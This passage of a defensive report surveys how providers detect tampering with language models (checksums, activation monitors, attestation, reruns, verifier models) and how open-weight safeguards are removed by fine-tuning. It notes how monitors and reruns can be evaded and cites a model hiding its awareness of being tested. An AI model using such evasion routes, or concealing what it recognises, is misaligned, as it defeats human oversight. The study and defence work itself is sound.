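In a language model, many small errors make no difference to the output, so redoing every faulty calculation wastes energy. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a circuit that ignores small errors and triggers a recalculation only when there are enough large ones. They simulated the errors that appear when a chip runs at a lower voltage to save power. In one model with 1.3 billion weights, these errors raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use.

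The design assumes that the weights arrive from memory intact. If a fault changes the weight 4 to 8 before the calculation starts, the results become 17 and 63, which add up to 80. The column totals become 4 and 10, and 4 × 5 + 10 × 6 is also 80. The corrupted weight enters both calculations, so the check passes. A provider could avoid this common-cause failure by storing column totals calculated earlier from clean weights. The check would then compare 80 with the correct total of 56, and the mismatch would reveal the fault.

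Xie and colleagues also chose the thresholds to let perplexity rise by up to 0.3 or accuracy fall by up to half a percentage point. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker could do a lot of harm while keeping average quality within those limits. Steering would pass the check at any threshold, because the chip multiplies the altered activations correctly.

### Monitoring activations

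A provider has to examine the activations to detect steering while it happens. Unlike the model's own reports, a monitor outside the model can use a signal that never reaches the answer, like the one Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in a Qwen model.

Probes are the simplest monitors, but the one that Subhnil and colleagues tested usually still favoured an answer ruined by a single wrong step. Newer monitors translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6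 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description can be wrong or misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods, but a provider can't easily do that for every response.

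Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools of this kind already support Anthropic's production monitors, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. He writes that Anthropic wants them because a monitor that reads only text will miss more as models write down less of their reasoning. He notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

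Anthropic's work aims mainly to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, and an outsider's interference may look different. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect steering mostly missed vectors unlike those they were trained on, and an outside monitor could have the same weakness. A monitor built for the original model may also misread the activations of a model whose weights have changed. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

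### Proving which software is running

Most of these checks run on the same machine as the model, so they are only as trustworthy as that machine's software. Confidential computing tries to protect the software by having the processor encrypt a program's memory and keep the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. In remote attestation, the processor also hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A remote computer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

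If an intruder replaces the serving software with a version that adds a steering vector, the hashes no longer match, and the remote computer can refuse to release the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation can protect against this kind of tampering with activations, which a hash of the weights would miss.

However, the provider now has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, or the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) could fail. Attestation also ties the provider to particular GPUs, and the version in *FlashProve-Next* doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

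Fault injection can also undermine trust in attestation. The voltage attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* targeted the small security processor inside AMD's server chips, which signs attestations for AMD's confidential-computing system. Someone who can run unauthorised code on that processor may be able to make it sign attestations for software that isn't running. The attack needs physical access, so the most likely attacker is someone who works in the data centre.

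A genuine attestation shows only that the expected software started. If that software has a security flaw, an intruder can exploit it afterwards without changing the hash taken at startup. Attestation also does not protect against attacks made through prompts, because the approved software processes them as usual.

### Rerunning a sample of responses

Rerunning some of the model's work can reveal changes to both weights and activations. The provider saves each prompt and response, then feeds a sample of them to a clean copy of the model on separate hardware. If the clean copy would have written something different, one of the two runs went wrong. Checking a response is faster than writing it, because the model can process a finished text all at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, measured in tokens per second.

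Two correct runs can differ because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that simply comparing outputs is therefore not enough. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times and set to choose the most likely token each time, produced 80 different outputs.

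Their own method measures how large each disagreement is. A model normally picks tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, which the checker can reuse. For each possible token, the model's raw score ℓ and a random number g give a final score

z = ℓ + T g

where T controls how much randomness the provider allows. The model picks the token with the highest z. The checker calculates the same scores and measures the gap between its own choice and the token in the response:

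δ = z(checker's choice) − z(token in the response)

If the checker's choice scores 7.30 and the token in the response scores 7.28, rounding could easily explain the difference, but it probably couldn't if the token in the response scored only 4.10.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could tell a model compressed to 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In the largest model, the method had trouble detecting the smallest changes when the normal runs came from several types of GPU.

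Karvonen and colleagues tested wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not steering or disabled checks. A disabled check might change only a few words, such as "this works" instead of "not 28". There would then be a few large gaps among thousands of tiny ones, and an average could hide them. The researchers had this problem with rare bugs, and found that giving more weight to large gaps improved detection.

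They also compared compressed fingerprints of the activations, which identified the 4-bit model after only two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated the text. An intruder who controls the server could change a response and run the clean model on the changed text to produce a matching fingerprint.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that providers can often rerun a model and get exactly the same results. To do so, they have to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was split between GPUs, and the number of requests processed together at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except with some compressed models, where the software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for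 ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of the results from four types of NVIDIA GPU, in tests on parts of a model with 4 billion weights. A rerun on an ordinary processor wouldn't share a GPU fault with the original.

The chance of catching tampering depends on how many responses the provider reruns. If a share p of all responses is altered and the provider reruns k of them at random, the chance of including at least one altered response is

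1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In Cankaya's example, 0.1% of records are false and 3,200 reruns give a 96% chance of detection. He estimates that about three server processors could do the raw arithmetic for that many reruns in a day, but that at least ten times as many would be needed to handle the extra work of imitating a GPU.

A provider is less likely to catch an attacker who alters only a few responses. If the provider reruns a random share s of all responses and the attacker alters n of them, the chance of rerunning at least one altered response is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

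| Share of responses rerun | Chance of detection, 1 altered | 100 altered | 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that a rerun always detects an altered response. If it detects only half of them, rerunning 1% works like rerunning 0.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 altered responses falls from 63% to 39%. Random reruns are therefore good at revealing a persistent fault, such as a corrupted weight, but poor at catching a single response that an attacker chose to alter. They also usually happen after the user has received the response. Before an irreversible action, such as a large payment, the provider would need to rerun the response every time and wait for the result.

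A rerun has the same fault as the original if both servers load the same altered file. A rerun on a clean model also reproduces the effect of a malicious prompt exactly, because the model receives the same prompt.

Customers usually can't do these checks. *FlashProve-Next* notes that a customer of a closed model doesn't have its weights, and that a signed receipt from the provider comes from the party under suspicion. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof would let the provider prove that it ran the right computation without revealing the weights. But the most efficient earlier system that *FlashProve-Next* cites takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a model takes to read the prompt. It also proves the result for a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, not for the one that wrote the response. A provider worried about intruders on its own servers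 doesn't need such a proof, because it can trust its own rerun.

### Checking the answer by other means

A provider can also check the model's answer without examining how the model produced it. If the answer is a program, the provider can run tests on it. If the answer is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, the provider can use a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Tampering with the model does not affect either tool, and no prompt can make a proof checker accept an invalid step.

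Tests and proof checkers stop being independent of the model if the model decides what they check. A model that misunderstands a task may write a wrong program and tests that expect the same wrong result. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the model may have translated the user's question into the wrong statement. The tests or the statement should therefore come from a source other than the model, or a person should at least check them against the original request.

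Most tasks have no such test, so providers use a second model as a verifier. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one frontier model review the actions and written reasoning of another. It also says that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening.

A verifier can be quite accurate under good conditions. Before using Claude Opus 5.5 to find mistakes in maths solutions, Theron tested it on 200 solutions that people had already marked. It found the exact step of the first mistake in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones. But it was given the correct solution to each problem, which a verifier in use normally wouldn't have.

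Which faults a verifier can catch depends on what it shares with the model it checks. Like a rerun, a second copy of the same model on another server is unaffected by faults confined to the first server, but it is affected if both servers have loaded the same altered file. It would also tend to miss the same hard-to-spot mistakes as the first copy. A model from a different developer shares no weights with the original, though similar training data may give it some of the same weaknesses.

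Either verifier may be vulnerable to a malicious document if it reads that document too. The provider can reduce this risk by showing the verifier only the user's request and the model's output or planned action. By comparing the two, the verifier can also catch a model that has lost track of the question, as the models that Yang and colleagues tested did. For this, it needs to get the request from the provider's records and not from the model's summary of it. A verifier that hasn't read the document can notice that the model is about to send money when the user asked for a summary, but it can't tell whether a summary of the document is accurate.

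The provider also has to decide what to do when the verifier raises an alarm. Asking the model to reconsider is cheap, but because false alarms can cost right answers, Theron calculated how often an alarm has to be right for this to be worthwhile. If a warning raises the success rate after a real mistake by G percentage points and lowers it after a correct step by L points, the share of alarms that are right must be greater than

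L / (G + L)

In one test with a Llama model, G was 10.2 and L was 13.0, so at least 56% of alarms had to be right. This minimum ranged from 20.5% to 81.4% across four models and two sets of instructions.

This gets harder to achieve as mistakes get rarer. Suppose a verifier flags 85% of faulty answers and 3% of sound ones. If one answer in 20 is faulty, about 60% of the answers it flags are faulty. If one in 100 is faulty, only 22% of the flagged answers are, and at that rate asking the model to reconsider would do more harm than good in nearly all of Theron's tests.

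Even after a correct warning, a model often fails to correct its answer. When Theron told the models which step contained the mistake, they reached the right answer in only 13% to 43% of attempts. A model with a disabled check might do worse, because it would judge its second attempt with the same broken check. It is safer to hold the answer back and have a clean server or a person handle the request. This takes longer, but a false alarm won't spoil a correct answer.

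### What each defence covers

The table assumes that the provider has set up each defence properly and that the attacker doesn't control the defence itself.

| Defence | Changed weights | Changed activations | Malicious input | Reported cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash at loading | Yes, in the stored file | No | No | One pass through the file at each load |
| Repeated checks in memory | Yes | Only in stored blocks | No | 0.41% more running time in one chip design |
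| Rotated weights | Limits damage from a small number of flips | No | No | 0.5% to 14.1% more running time |
| Checksums on arithmetic | Only with totals from clean weights | Hardware errors, but not steering | No | 1.42% more chip area, 1.79% more power |
| Activation monitors | Uncertain | Partly | Partly | Access to activations; still unreliable |
| Confidential computing and attestation | Yes, if other software on the machine makes the change | Yes, if the change needs different serving software | No | Particular chips, and trust in their manufacturer |
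| Reruns on separate hardware | Yes, if the second copy is clean | Yes | No | Less than 1% more computing to rerun 1% of responses |
| Tests and proof checkers | Yes, if the error affects a result they can test | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, under the same condition | A test or formal statement from outside the model |
| Separate verifier model | Yes, if it has different weights | Yes | Partly, if it doesn't read the malicious text | A second model, and time lost to false alarms |

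## What can protect a model whose weights are public?

The protection available depends on whether the person running the model wants its checks to work. Someone who downloads an open-weight model for help with a crime wants to remove the compliance check, and can keep working on a private copy until they succeed. An honest user wants every check intact but may download a copy that somebody else has altered. No known technical measure can fully stop people from removing a check from their own copies. Honest users are much easier to protect, because they will cooperate with the defence.

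The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) describes how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, so that people with no technical skill can download the altered model. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI is a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

### Why owners can remove any check

Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that screens its answers. Anyone running a private copy can leave the filter out. Safeguards in the weights take more work to remove, but someone with the weights can steer the model, remove the refusal direction or train the model further. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning and data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an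 older experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing.

A public model is also easier to attack than a bank card. A card can shut itself down after several failed attempts, but a model is a file, so an attacker who ruins one copy can start again with another. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the released model and then decide how long to train.

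One kind of defence tries to make an attacker's fine-tuning very slow. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, and the steps must be smaller when the model's error curves more sharply as the weights change. If L is the sharpest curvature, the largest safe step is about 1/L. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 1. The developer can replace this with two multiplications, first by 100 and then by 0.01, without changing the output. But the error now curves 10,000 times as sharply when the second number changes, so the attacker's steps must be 10,000 times smaller.

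Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defence that slowed ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training by accepting a linear increase in the model's size. Their proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, but not every defence. Such methods may still be useful against accidents, where nobody is trying to undo them.

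### Training a model to resist changes

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and found two main strategies. Some defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse as it does, so the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless.

Several defences in both groups rehearse the attack. During training, the developer simulates a short attack that would change the weights from θ to θ′, and then minimises

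ordinary training loss(θ) + λR(θ′)

R is a penalty on the attacked model, and λ sets how much it counts. The developer makes R large when the attacked model complies, if the goal is to keep it refusing, or when it is still useful, if the goal is to make it collapse. Both methods prepare the model for the simulated attack, but a real attacker can train for much longer.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three training speeds. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by 0.37 on average. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

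One combination of defence and model withstood the attacks: the defence VAA kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model answered only 42.5% of general questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. The researchers ran each attack once and note that a longer attack might have succeeded.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claimed and tested resistance across the field. Developers of defences often report that a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but when other researchers tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred.

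Even that figure depends on the training speed, meaning how much each step changes the model. Rosati and colleagues tested nine earlier defences meant to keep a Llama model from relearning hazardous biology. At one speed, accuracy on a test of this knowledge rose from 20–34% to 61–64% after an average of 23 to 70 steps, depending on the defence. At the slowest speed, a model protected by a defence called TAR still scored only 31% after 510 steps. A developer who tested only at that speed would have thought the defence worked.

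### Nine attacks on 21 models

Researchers have tested these defences with different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Eight attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbed its activations. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

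StrongREJECT measured harmfulness by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could seem successful when the model complied with everything but gave answers too poor to help anyone.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. Of these, TAR lowered the score under the worst attack the most, from 0.88 to 0.76, but the hardened model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so part of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being less capable.

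A defence called CRL preserved the model's general ability and reduced accidental damage from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences changed the harmfulness score by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet harmfulness averaged at least 0.70 after malicious attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

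The results were better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps on mostly harmless data. A defence called Booster, which the researchers tuned for this attack, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in a Llama model. Booster might help a company that sells fine-tuning and can limit what customers do. It offers little protection once anyone can download the weights, because the full-strength attack raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 in every tuned model.

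On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the attack on activations was milder than the malicious fine-tuning attacks. But someone with the weights can use either method, so resistance to one doesn't make the model safe. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families, which suggests that size doesn't help much.

### Knowledge that a model never learns

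A developer can also try to keep a dangerous capability out of the model, instead of guarding it with a refusal, by filtering the training data to remove, for example, technical texts about biological weapons. An attacker who removes the compliance check then gets a model that no longer refuses but lacks the information to answer, so the attacker still has to teach it the missing material.

Teaching a model the material filtered from its training data seems to take far more effort than undoing a refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtered models of 6.9 billion weights still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, reports that filtering is ten times as effective as defences added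 after training.

Developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. It isn't yet clear whether the effects of filtering last as well in such models as in language models.

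Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence to data filtering. They trained models from scratch, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data, then used some of it to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

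| Size of model (weights) | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

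The third column shows unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose something it has learned. Unlearning added little at any model size, while suppression helped more in larger models. In the largest model, an attacker needed 20 times as much text with suppression as with filtering alone. That model still predicted general text almost as well, but it got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

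Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data, and an attacker could easily collect that much medical text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lasted much longer under attack, but the two tests measure different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi found some sign of this. After a much longer attack, their largest suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

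Casper and colleagues describe several limits of filtering. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, or for very narrow topics. It may also be impractical where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap, as in computer security. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' models could answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer, and many models can now search the web for such texts.

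Filtering also can't protect a model's check on whether its answers are correct. An attacker can sabotage this check even if the model contains no dangerous knowledge. The developer can't filter out the arithmetic and logic the check relies on, because the model also needs them to solve problems.

### Copies that somebody else has altered

Honest users first need to know whether they have the file that the developer released. The developer can sign the file's hash, as a provider does for its own servers, and the user's software can refuse to load a file that doesn't match. The user has to get the developer's public key from a reliable source, because someone who publishes a fake model can publish a fake key with it. With the right key, verifying the file protects every kind of self-checking, even if nobody knows which weights the self-checking depends on.

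Compressed and fine-tuned versions won't match the developer's signature, so the safest option is for users to download the signed original and compress it themselves. Otherwise, each publisher can sign its own version and name the signed version it started from. If one version turns out to be harmful, users can then trace which later versions came from it.

A signature shows who published a file, not whether the changes were harmless. A publisher can sign a model it has deliberately sabotaged, or one whose self-checking it has accidentally damaged by fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

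Researchers are working on ways to test a publisher's account of a model's history. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use a model's weights to infer which model it was derived from, and cryptographic records that can prove how a developer trained a model. The inference methods could expose a publisher who lies about the starting model, but neither they nor the records show whether the model still catches its own mistakes.

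Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where most people get open-weight models, could require signatures and remove altered copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Removal and warnings should work better for honest users, who have good reason to replace a bad copy once they hear about it. But the developer can't make them install the replacement, whereas a provider that runs a model on its own servers can update it there.

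### When should developers release weights?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the developer's most important decision comes before release. *MAIAM* recounts that a 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to monitor the risks and act on them. More recent proposals don't oppose open release in general either, but they differ over how much a developer should have to show before releasing a model.

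The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from models and tools that people already have. It warns that small increases can compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, although no single release looks alarming. The report also says developers shouldn't release a model without testing what it can do after somebody fine-tunes it and removes its protections.

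Casper and colleagues say that few developers publish such tests. They know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from harmful fine-tuning done before release. They recommend opening access in stages, so that the developer can watch for problems while it can still withdraw the model.

Concordia AI and Z.AI turn this approach into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
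|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Release the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protection from the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages or to approved users, or offer the model as a service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first. Z.AI then offered it as a service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

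Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* for openness with graded safeguards. They value open models for research, innovation and wider access to AI, but want developers to release an advanced model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. A test of marginal risk, which considers only the risk a release adds, might allow a model because a similar one is already public, but their standard would still require that evidence.

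Given the tampering experiments, a developer can't show that a capable model is safe to release by showing that it refuses harmful requests, because somebody will probably remove the refusals. The developer has to base the safety case on what the model can do without them, which is how Concordia AI and Z.AI define the green zone.

Keeping weights private also hinders research on self-checking. Access to the weights let Lee and colleagues disable attention heads and let Phan and colleagues steer models away from correcting errors. If developers released the weights only of models well behind the best ones, independent researchers would find it harder to learn whether the same results hold in the best models.

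### No test for damaged error-checking

These release proposals focus on misuse, so the tests they call for measure how much harm a modified model could do. None of the tampering experiments described here measured whether a model still caught its own mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' software includes tests of mathematics and coding, but these score only the final answers.

The limit on lost ability in their experiments isn't a good substitute. It allows a model that scores 45% on MMLU-Pro to lose 4.5 percentage points. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck they recognised, average accuracy on mathematics fell by at most 2.5 points. The two tests differ, but the comparison suggests that a model could lose many of its written checks and still stay within the limit.

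A more direct test would compare how often the original and modified models accept wrong answers and reject right ones. It would need to include mistakes the models made themselves, because models that catch planted errors often miss their own. Publishers could run the test on every compressed or fine-tuned version, and hosting platforms could show the results next to the signature. Some of the test problems would have to stay private so that nobody could train an altered model to pass.
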